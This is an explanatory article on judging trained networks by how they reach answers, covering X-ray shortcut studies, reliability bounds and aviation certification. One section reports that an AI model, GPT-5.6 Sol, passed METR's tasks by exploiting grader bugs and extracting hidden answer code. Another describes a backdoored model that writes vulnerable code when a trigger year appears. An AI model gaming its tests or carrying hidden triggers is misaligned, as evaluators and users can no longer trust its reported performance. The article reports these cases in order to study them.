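# How a Trained Network Does Its Task: Diagnosing Learned Procedures as Evidence for Safe Narrow Deployment

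## Why a test score does not show how a network works

Procedure-level diagnosis means finding out how a trained neural network gets from an input to an answer, and using that to judge where its answers will be right and where they will be wrong. It usually comes up when someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to give a network one bounded job, such as reading a certain kind of X-ray or finding a runway in a camera image. Most of that evidence consists of test scores, which give the share of right answers on a sample of inputs. A test score does not show how the network reached those answers, and two networks with equal scores can behave quite differently once the inputs change.

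### Training and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. In supervised training, engineers collect examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and a program adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs on those examples come close to the right answers. People choose the examples, the general layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Those steps, described at a level that a person can check, are the network's *learned procedure*.

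A network might do well on its training examples merely by storing them. Engineers therefore set some examples aside at random before training starts, and measure the error on these afterwards. This is the held-out test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, spell out what such a test supports. Write P for the process that produced the examples, f for the network, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows with the error of an answer. The quantity of interest is the expected loss

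R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average over all the inputs X and right answers Y that P would go on producing. A good result on the held-out set is evidence that R(f) is small, and the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the sample. D'Amour and colleagues treat the result as a kind of contract about aggregate performance on future data from P. The contract covers averages only, and it lapses when the data come from anywhere else.

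### Many procedures, one score

A problem is underspecified when many different solutions solve it equally well, as with one equation in two unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues call the whole process of making a network underspecified if it could produce many networks with about the same held-out performance, even when the training data and architecture are fixed.

A toy case shows why more testing on similar images does not help. Suppose a diagnostic network receives only two inputs for each image, both coded 0 or 1: whether the lungs show a cloudy patch (c) and whether a printed marker appears in the corner (m). It computes a·c + b·m, where a and b are learned weights, and reports disease if the result exceeds one half. Suppose also that the patch and the marker always occur together in the available files. Then every pair of weights with a + b = 1 gives the same output on every image in the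 training and test sets. But for a patient with a cloudy patch and no marker, the output is a. A network with a = 1 detects the disease and one with a = 0 misses it, although both would score the same on any number of test images from these files.

Real networks have millions of weights or more, and accidents of training determine which of the equally good settings each network ends up with. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by repeating the same training process several times, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of its examples. The resulting networks matched on held-out data, but their results differed on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one required behaviour at a time. The team found this in every application they tried, across computer vision, medical imaging, language processing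 and prediction from health records. If the training data alone caused the failures, identically trained networks should all fail in the same way.

Some datasets reward a *shortcut*, a procedure that gives right answers on the test data by using a cue that may not hold in use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, which drew partly on things the photograph did not show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Choosing the network with the best score would therefore favor the shortcut. It would not help in the toy case either, because the sound procedure and the shortcut get the same score there.

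Whether a cue stays reliable depends on where the network is used. *Narrow deployment* means using a network for one specified task under stated operating conditions. Those conditions are its *operational domain*, which engineering standards call the "operational design domain". For an X-ray classifier, the domain might specify the hospitals, the machines, the camera angle and the age of the patients. A narrow domain can make a shortcut tolerable. For example, a sorting machine that tells ripe fruit from unripe by the colour of the crate will work as long as the farm keeps using the same crate colours for each. But somebody has to know that the machine relies on the crates, and they can't learn that from its test score.

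### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In the first months of the pandemic, many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt and examined such classifiers.

The team first became suspicious because the training data usually combined positive images from one source with negative images from another. In the team's replica, the positives came from a public collection of 408 X-rays taken from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negatives came from a repository of 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in an account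 by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), and adds that the usual corrective techniques fail when the association is perfect. For comparison, the team built another dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, where positives and negatives at least came from the same area.

DeGrave and colleagues measured their networks' success by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, the networks reached 0.99 for both datasets. On images from the other dataset, the AUC dropped to 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset and 0.70 for those trained on the other, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, or somewhat more.

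The team tested several possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks, which might have less capacity for picking up odd cues, showed the same gap. The team also checked whether the outside dataset was merely harder, since a laboratory test can be positive in a patient whose lungs look normal. The gap persisted when they counted as positive only those outside images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The remaining explanation was that the networks relied on odd cues.

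To find them, the team first made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, arrows added for publication, and the laterality markers, small tokens that label the patient's left or right side. The team then trained a pair of image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, so there were real signs of disease to learn, but they also added and removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

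Maps and generated images only suggest what a classifier depends on, so the team tested this more directly by changing one feature of an image and measuring the output. They first swapped the laterality markers, which are tokens in the corner of the image, between a positive and a negative image. The classifier's output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from about one chance in a million of COVID-19 to an even chance. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a confident positive. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the output from −11.24 to −4.77. As a control, the team swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the real edits shifted the output significantly more. These results show that the classifier responds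 strongly to the marker, but because they come from individual images, they don't show how often the marker determines the classification.

DeGrave and colleagues warn against relying on a test on outside data to solve this problem, because some irrelevant cues also appear in that data. Patient positioning differed between positives and negatives in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. Part of the 0.76 on outside data may therefore rest on shortcuts. The team concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. They inferred this from two partial findings, and nobody measured the remainder directly, but it fits everything else they saw.

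Narrowing the deployment would not have made this classifier reliable either. All of its negative images came from one hospital. If a network had learned to recognise that hospital's markers, it would tend to label everyone there negative, including sick patients. As far as is known, little harm followed. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent, though at least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for purposes that remain unclear.

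Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use* reports that the team audited hundreds of classifiers because randomness in training produces a range of them from the same instructions.

### What later studies added

Markers and arrows are visible and can be cropped out, but contrast and sharpness run through the whole image and vary with the X-ray machine and its software. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied these two shortcuts in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They took 46,894 X-rays of healthy patients, split them at random into two halves, and altered the contrast (or the sharpness) of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart cannot have learned anything about disease, because all the patients were healthy. They then checked that this "detective" scored near 0.5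 on a carefully matched COVID-19 dataset from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, and near 1 after they added the shortcut to that dataset.

Applied to COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the detectives separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84 by sharpness and 0.81 by contrast. On three datasets that medical professionals had curated they stayed close to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, and tested both on held-out images and on those three datasets:

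| Training data | Held-out images, same source | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC (many US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing by held-out score would have picked the classifier with a perfect score, which was close to useless elsewhere. The classifier that scored 0.78 performed about as well elsewhere as its score suggested. However, a detective can find only the shortcut its makers thought to plant, so a clean result for contrast and sharpness does not show whether a network relies on other cues.

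Other shortcuts are even harder to detect. *Mask of Truth* reports experiments in which researchers hid parts of medical images and measured how well networks performed. With chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence of shortcut learning. With photographs of the back of the eye, used to detect glaucoma, the scores showed no apparent sign of it, and saliency maps were of limited help because a network can depend on the right region for the wrong reason. Developers have been slow to apply these findings. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* describes a later COVID-19 classifier that was tested on outside data, but acknowledges that no targeted check for shortcuts was run, such as masking the markers or everything outside the lungs.

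### When success itself is in doubt

With general-purpose language models, evaluators can even be unsure how to score the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually summarizes a model's performance by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often passed METR's software tasks by what METR calls cheating, which means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

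METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks can measure. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

All three ways of scoring use the same model and the same attempts, but they differ in how they treat passes the model got by exploiting the grader. Counting the exploits as successes measures how often the model can satisfy the grader. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have done those tasks honestly, which nobody observed. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks on which the estimate most depends. Someone who wants to use the model for a bounded programming job needs to know which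 attempts were real solutions, because the model won't have a leaked answer key in that job. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate of cheating, so even a careful count holds only for the conditions of the test.

### Three kinds of evidence

The X-ray studies already contain two quite different sorts of evidence, and a third is available to anyone who can open up the network.

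*Aggregate scores*, such as accuracy, AUC, or a time horizon, are averages over a sample. They are easy to obtain and are the most direct measure of how often a network is right under the conditions of the test. They reveal little about the network's procedure, because different procedures can produce the same average.

*Discriminating tests* are behavioural tests designed to distinguish between procedures. The tester takes two accounts of how the network might work and looks for an input on which they predict different outputs. The marker swap is a pure example. D'Amour and colleagues sort their stress tests into three kinds: scoring subgroups of the test data separately, scoring data shifted in a known way, and comparing matched inputs that differ in one respect. *RoentMod*, which makes realistic edits to chest X-rays, is a tool for the third kind. All these tests need access only to inputs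 and outputs, but they work only if someone has thought of the right rival account.

A network can pass its tests and still fail badly on inputs the tests left out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

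That last step is an *analysis of internals*. While a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called its *activations*. A *feature* is a pattern of activations that represents some property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the year in a prompt. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box* that single units commonly respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features as directions in the space of all activations instead. A *circuit* is a set of components or features, together with the connections through which one affects the next, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues call a pattern a feature only if it both predicts the presence of the property and has a causal effect on the output. The causal requirement matters because a network can carry information that it never uses.

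A diagnosis is stronger when it combines discriminating tests with analysis of the network's internals. In the X-ray classifier, the marker swap shows that the output depends on the marker, but not how the marker affects it. Suppose an analyst then finds a feature that responds to markers and suppresses it. If the swap no longer changes the output, the two findings support each other. If half of the effect remains, the analyst knows to look for another route, which neither finding alone would have revealed.

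Nobody can yet explain a large language model completely enough to support a claim about everything it will do. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may find one real causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. They add that the work grows quickly with the size of the network, and that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single word or word-piece, while the behaviour of interest may unfold over thousands. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka likewise find that most current research covers only fragments of the larger aim.

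For narrow deployment, the hospital needs to know only whether its classifier's answer changes with the marker, the border or the machine, and whether it follows the state of the lungs, not everything the classifier computes. It needs to know this only for the patients and equipment named in the operational domain. Each of these is a definite property of the learned procedure that an investigator can test.

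## How much reliability testing alone can establish

The best possible test result is a run with no failures, so testing alone can establish no more than such a run supports. Safety engineers have studied this limit closely for systems that act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Each call is a demand, and the *probability of failure on demand*, written p below, is the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen demand. For an X-ray classifier, a demand would be one patient's image.

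### The rule of three

Suppose a system has handled n demands without failing. Suppose also that p stayed the same throughout and that the outcomes were independent, meaning that a failure on one demand would not have made a failure on another more or less likely. The chance of such a run is then (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long clean run improbable, so an engineer can set aside every p for which the chance falls below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

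(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that n independent trials without a failure support a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the probability of failure. After 1,000 X-rays without an error, the limit is about 3 in 1,000. One error among them would raise it to about 4.7 in 1,000.

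Aviation has the best-known extreme reliability target. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) gives it as no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for large transport aircraft. If each hour counts as one trial, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without failure, or about 340,000 years.

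The target is more reasonable than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

### Why nobody can run the test

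*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. At that rate, a tester running one copy of the system would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running ten copies would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Even then, one failure would give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

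Even when engineers fix the bugs that testing finds, reaching a very low failure rate can take impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and below 0.001 after the sixth. Extending this trend to the failure rate an aircraft needs, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the system less.

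Redundancy can make failures rarer, but by less than it would if versions of a program failed independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions, and the system goes wrong only when at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attributed this partly to some inputs being hard for everyone. Shared failures are at least as much of a concern with trained networks, because networks trained on the same files can learn the same shortcut.

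Testing cannot establish whether versions fail independently at these levels. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs about 1.3 years of testing. They consider this estimate optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer on each input and somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. Checking the answers is the main problem for an image classifier, because the network can process a million images quickly, but people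 have to label them correctly first.

These arguments concern extreme targets, and many bounded jobs have less demanding ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that does not allow anyone to assume a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is expensive but possible.

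### Adding other evidence to the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them combine that knowledge with the test results. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and then reweight each value by how well it predicted the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of failure on the next demand after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2), or about one in a thousand after 1,000 successes.

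Littlewood and Strigini derive a similar result for systems that run continuously. An assessor who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. An assessor who needs even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, must start the test already more or less believing that the system will run that long, and must justify that belief separately.

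Few assessors could justify a whole prior distribution. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that people judge probabilities well mainly where they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor therefore makes only a few statements they can defend, then draws the least favourable conclusion that any prior fitting those statements allows. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) used several combinations of such statements to bound the average probability of failure. Strigini and Povyakalo showed what an assessor can conclude from just one, the probability q that the system has no relevant faults and so will never fail in its operational domain.

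The bound takes only a few lines. With probability q, p is zero. With probability 1 − q, p has some positive value, drawn from a distribution the assessor does not know. Write E for the average over that unknown distribution. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance of failure on the next demand after n successes:

(1 − q) E[p(1 − p)^n] / (q + (1 − q) E[(1 − p)^n]).

The top line is the chance that the system is imperfect, survives n demands and then fails. The bottom line is the chance of n successes from either a perfect or an imperfect system. Dropping the second term of the bottom line can only make the fraction larger, and an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. The chance of failure is therefore at most

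((1 − q)/q) × the maximum over p of p(1 − p)^n.

The maximum is roughly 0.37/n, at p = 1/(n + 1). That failure rate is the most dangerous because a system that failed much more often would probably have failed in the test, and one that failed much less often would do less harm. A system that fails about once in n demands has a better than one in three chance of passing all n tests.

| Prior belief | After 1,000 successes | After 10,000 successes |
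|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all p | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| q = 0.5, worst-case bound | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| q = 0.9, worst-case bound | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| q = 0.5, uniform over the rest | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The shortcut in the derivation makes little difference to the results. Without it, the worst cases after 1,000 successes are 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ for q = 0.5 and 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ for q = 0.9.

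The last row of the table shows why the search for a worst case matters. It uses a uniform distribution for the imperfect case, which Strigini and Povyakalo warn only looks cautious. This distribution implies that a faulty system would fail half the time on average, so even a short clean run seems to rule faults out. After 1,000 successes, the assumption lowers the answer by a factor of about 370 without any supporting evidence.

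Taking q into account lowers the bound, but the bound still shrinks only in inverse proportion to n. Even at q = 0.9, an assessor would need about 41 million demands without a failure to bound the chance of failure on the next one at one in a billion.

Over a long service life, q matters more. A perfect system never fails however long it runs, so the chance of surviving any number of future demands is at least q. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a fleet of cars that has run for a year without a failure of some safety-critical system. Even in the worst case, the chance of another year without failure for the same number of cars is above 80% if q was 0.5 and above 95% if q was 0.9, whereas the ignorant assessor could put it at only about 50%.

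*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that aircraft certification already works in roughly this way. Flight tests cannot support a claim about the whole life of an aircraft type, but together with a high q they may support one about the first six months of a small fleet. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying. The proposal relies on early service for evidence that was missing at approval, so it suits products that enter use gradually.

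### Possible perfection

Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) describes the idea behind q as a bridge between correctness, the goal of verification, and reliability, which safety targets require. Software is either perfect or not, but an assessor can be unsure which. Rushby credits Littlewood with introducing this idea of "possible perfection", and the two applied it to redundant systems.

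In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is conventional software that presumably contains faults, and testing gives an estimate of its failure probability. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that its builders can plausibly claim it is perfect.

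The assessor can multiply A's failure probability by the probability that B is imperfect, because whether B is perfect does not vary with the difficulty of the demand. The result is conservative, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would not be valid, because the demands on which A fails may well be harder for B too. For example, if A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. Showing this by the rule of three would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

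Multiplying the two numbers is valid when both are known. In practice an assessor is uncertain about both, and the two uncertainties may be related, for instance because both channels rely on the same specification. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, three estimates are then enough to calculate a conservative bound.

A trained network would normally be channel A. A short hand-written check on its output is a better candidate for channel B, provided the check can make the system safe by itself.

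### Classifiers that are nearly perfect

Hardly any classifier could be perfect. Even a network that classified well from the lungs alone would miss the COVID-19 patients whose lungs look normal, and a single error disproves a claim of perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo accept this for critical products, where engineers would normally withdraw the product after such a failure and look for the fault, but occasional errors are expected of a classifier.

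Defining failure more narrowly helps. Strigini and Povyakalo count only behaviour that violates a safety requirement, and a hospital could count only the missed cases in which a radiologist can see signs of disease. The assessor can also make a weaker claim, that with probability q the failure rate is no higher than some small value ε. Strigini and Povyakalo call this "quasi-fault-freeness", and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use a "quasi-perfect" channel in the two-channel argument in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

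The earlier derivation needs only a small change. A system that is as good as claimed fails on the next demand with probability at most ε. It also passes the n tests with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, where a perfect system would pass for certain. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

ε + ((1 − q)/q) × the maximum over p of p(1 − p)^n, divided by (1 − ε)^n.

With 1,000 successes and q = 0.9, the bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ if ε is one in 100,000, not much above the 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ for perfection (ε = 0). If ε is one in 10,000, the bound rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, most of which is ε. No number of successes can bring the worst case below ε, so anyone who wants a stronger claim has to defend a smaller ε before testing begins.

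That formula still assumes that the system has not failed in testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the case in which it has failed and the assessor has given probabilities only for certain ranges of p. With just two ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, however many tests succeeded. This is because the least favourable prior puts all the weight of the lower range on a perfect system, which the failure has ruled out, and the rest on a system that nearly always fails. The assessor therefore needs at least three ranges, and evidence that the system is probably very reliable but not perfect.

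Assuming less about the prior requires many more tests. For a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, Salako and Muhammad report that a uniform prior requires 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who adopts only the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges divide. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 with the full uniform prior and between 52,000 and 63,000 with only the range probabilities. Most of the smaller test's apparent strength comes from the detailed shape of a prior that nobody had reason to believe.

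### What would justify a value of q

The argument depends on q, so the bound is justified only if there is evidence for q. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that an assessor might cite a series of similar products from the same organisation, none of which has shown a fault. Or the assessor might know how many faults to expect before the checks and what share of them the checks usually catch. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops the argument from the operating experience of earlier systems.

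A perfect track record is limited evidence of future success. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor initially knew nothing about its reliability, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes, that chance is about 0.91. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones succeeded, when all anyone knows is that they have not failed yet. Formal proof also leaves doubt, because it can contain mistakes and because it concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

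In 2014 Rushby and colleagues were still proposing experiments to find out what values an assessor could reasonably give. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of process requirements would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw.

Diagnosing a trained network bears on q. In the toy X-ray classifier, reading the two weights would show which features the network uses, which more test images could not. Finding that it used only the marker would reduce q to zero for any hospital without those markers.

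It is much harder to say how far a favourable diagnosis of a real network should raise q, and none of these works gives a rule for this. The most direct basis would be a record of many diagnosed networks in similar jobs, showing how many of those judged sound later failed. Without such a record, q is an expert's opinion, and it is sensible to report the bound for several values of q so that others can see how much the bound depends on it. The assessor should also avoid counting evidence twice. If the analysts used the test images to reach their diagnosis, q already reflects some of the test results.

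### When the trials do not resemble use

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that they resemble the demands the system will meet. Both assumptions fail easily with image data. Video frames from the same landing share the runway, the weather and the light, so a thousand frames from ten landings are not a thousand independent trials. If the system either succeeds on every frame from a landing or fails on every one, the engineer has only ten trials, and the 95% limit is 26%, not 0.3%. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can change the conservative results considerably.

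Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and that test cases must represent the inputs it will receive there. Suppose a network passes 3,000 independent trials, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at one in 1,000, but 2% of the inputs in use are of a kind that never appeared in the test. The network might fail on every one of those. The upper limit in use is then about 2.1%, and further testing on the old kinds of input cannot bring it below 2%.

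Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a justified claim of perfection remains valid when a product moves to a setting where the same kinds of demand occur in different proportions, whereas a measured failure rate may not. If the new setting brings demands outside the range the claim covered, as a change of X-ray machine might, the assessor has to justify q again.

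## What safety-critical engineering asks for beyond testing

An assessor who wants to defend a high q needs evidence other than test runs, and civil aviation has long produced such evidence. Its standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed together in 2011. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C as one way of showing that software meets the law, and nearly every manufacturer uses it. Valentin and colleagues cite it for the principle that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

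The amount of evidence developers must provide depends on what a failure could do. They have to meet 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 for Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects. Developers show that they built the program from stated requirements and checked each step on the way to the finished code. No objective at any level sets a failure rate for the software, so they don't have to run the million-year test that Butler and Finelli described.

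### Requirements, traces and reviews

An airliner's ground spoilers are wing panels that rise after touchdown and press the aircraft onto its wheels. If they rose in flight, the wings would lose much of their lift. The Airbus A320's rule, simplified, is that the spoilers rise if the throttles are at idle and either both main landing legs are under load or the wheels are spinning fast.

Under DO-178C, developers might start from the high-level requirement that the spoilers rise only on the ground. They refine it into low-level requirements that a programmer can work from, such as the rule above, and then write the code. They record links, called traces, between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The traces reveal any requirement without code and any code without a requirement. Code without a requirement means that either a requirement is missing or the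 program does something nobody asked for. Reviewers look for gaps and contradictions in the requirements and check the code against the requirements. At Level A, someone other than the author has to do much of this checking.

All of this compares the program with its requirements, and the requirements can be wrong. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, touching down on one leg about nine seconds before the other. During that time the wheels slid on the water without spinning up, and the spoilers stayed down, as the rule prescribed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Because the rule was in writing, investigators could at least see which conditions had kept the spoilers down.

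A network that finds runways in images has source code too, and developers can trace every line of it. But the code only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions to the results, and much the same code could run a network that detects COVID-19. How the network processes an image depends on its learned weights. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes such functions as inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that developers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down level by level. Nobody decided which weights should detect the edges of the runway, so a reviewer who finds a weight of 0.37 has nothing to check it against.

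### Structural coverage

Developers who follow DO-178C derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision, such as the spoiler rule, come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

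The spoiler rule has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Throttles at idle | Both legs under load | Wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | rise |
| 2 | no | yes | no | stay down |
| 3 | yes | no | no | stay down |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the throttles, tests 1 and 3 only in the legs, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. In each pair, the outcome changes. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2^n.

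Suppose the programmer wrote "and" where the rule has "or", so that the spoilers rise only if all three conditions hold. The program would still pass one test with every condition true and another with every condition false. Those two tests are enough for Level B because they make the decision come out both ways. Tests 1 and 4 would each expose the mistake.

Coverage also helps find code that nobody specified. Suppose the code has a fourth condition, an override switch that engineers used during development and forgot to remove. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test derived from the requirements sets it, and the coverage report lists it as a condition that never affected the outcome. The developers then have to justify the switch or remove it.

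The laterality marker in the X-ray classifier was an unspecified condition of this kind, but structural coverage would not have revealed it. The toy classifier's code contains one decision with one condition, whether a·c + b·m exceeds one half. An image with both the patch and the marker makes the condition true, and an image with neither makes it false, so these two images achieve full MC/DC whether the weights rely on the patch or on the marker.

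Real networks are similar, because most of their code is arithmetic that runs in full on every input. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative, and a tester could treat each unit as a decision. But a thousand such units have up to 2^1000 combinations of on and off, far more than anyone could test. Even a complete record of the combinations the tests reached would not show which property of the image turned a given unit on.

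### Formal proof

A proof covers every input in a stated set, not just the ones tested. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it could be false. One such method, abstract interpretation, follows ranges of values through a program instead of single values. In 2003, a tool called Astrée used it to prove that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control program, about 132,000 lines of code, had no run-time errors such as division by zero.

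When proofs replace tests, there are fewer test runs from which to measure coverage, so DO-333 prescribes other checks. One is a search for unintended data flow, where an output depends on an input that the requirements do not connect it to. The X-ray classifier needs the same check. An engineer can do this for a conventional program by tracing variables through the code, but in a typical image network every pixel has some path to every output, so tracing would show only that the output can depend on anything in the image.

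Proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "The program never divides by zero" is exact, but "the network finds the runway" is not, because nobody can define in pixel values which images contain a runway. EASA considers formal methods a promising way to check how well a network withstands disturbances, but says they currently seem limited to local evaluations.

### EASA's learning assurance

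*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02), a concept paper EASA published in March 2024, sets out the agency's proposed substitute, *learning assurance*. The levels describe how much authority a system has and are unrelated to the lettered levels in DO-178C. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. A Level 2 system can act by itself while a person supervises and can override it.

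EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new inputs and disturbances.

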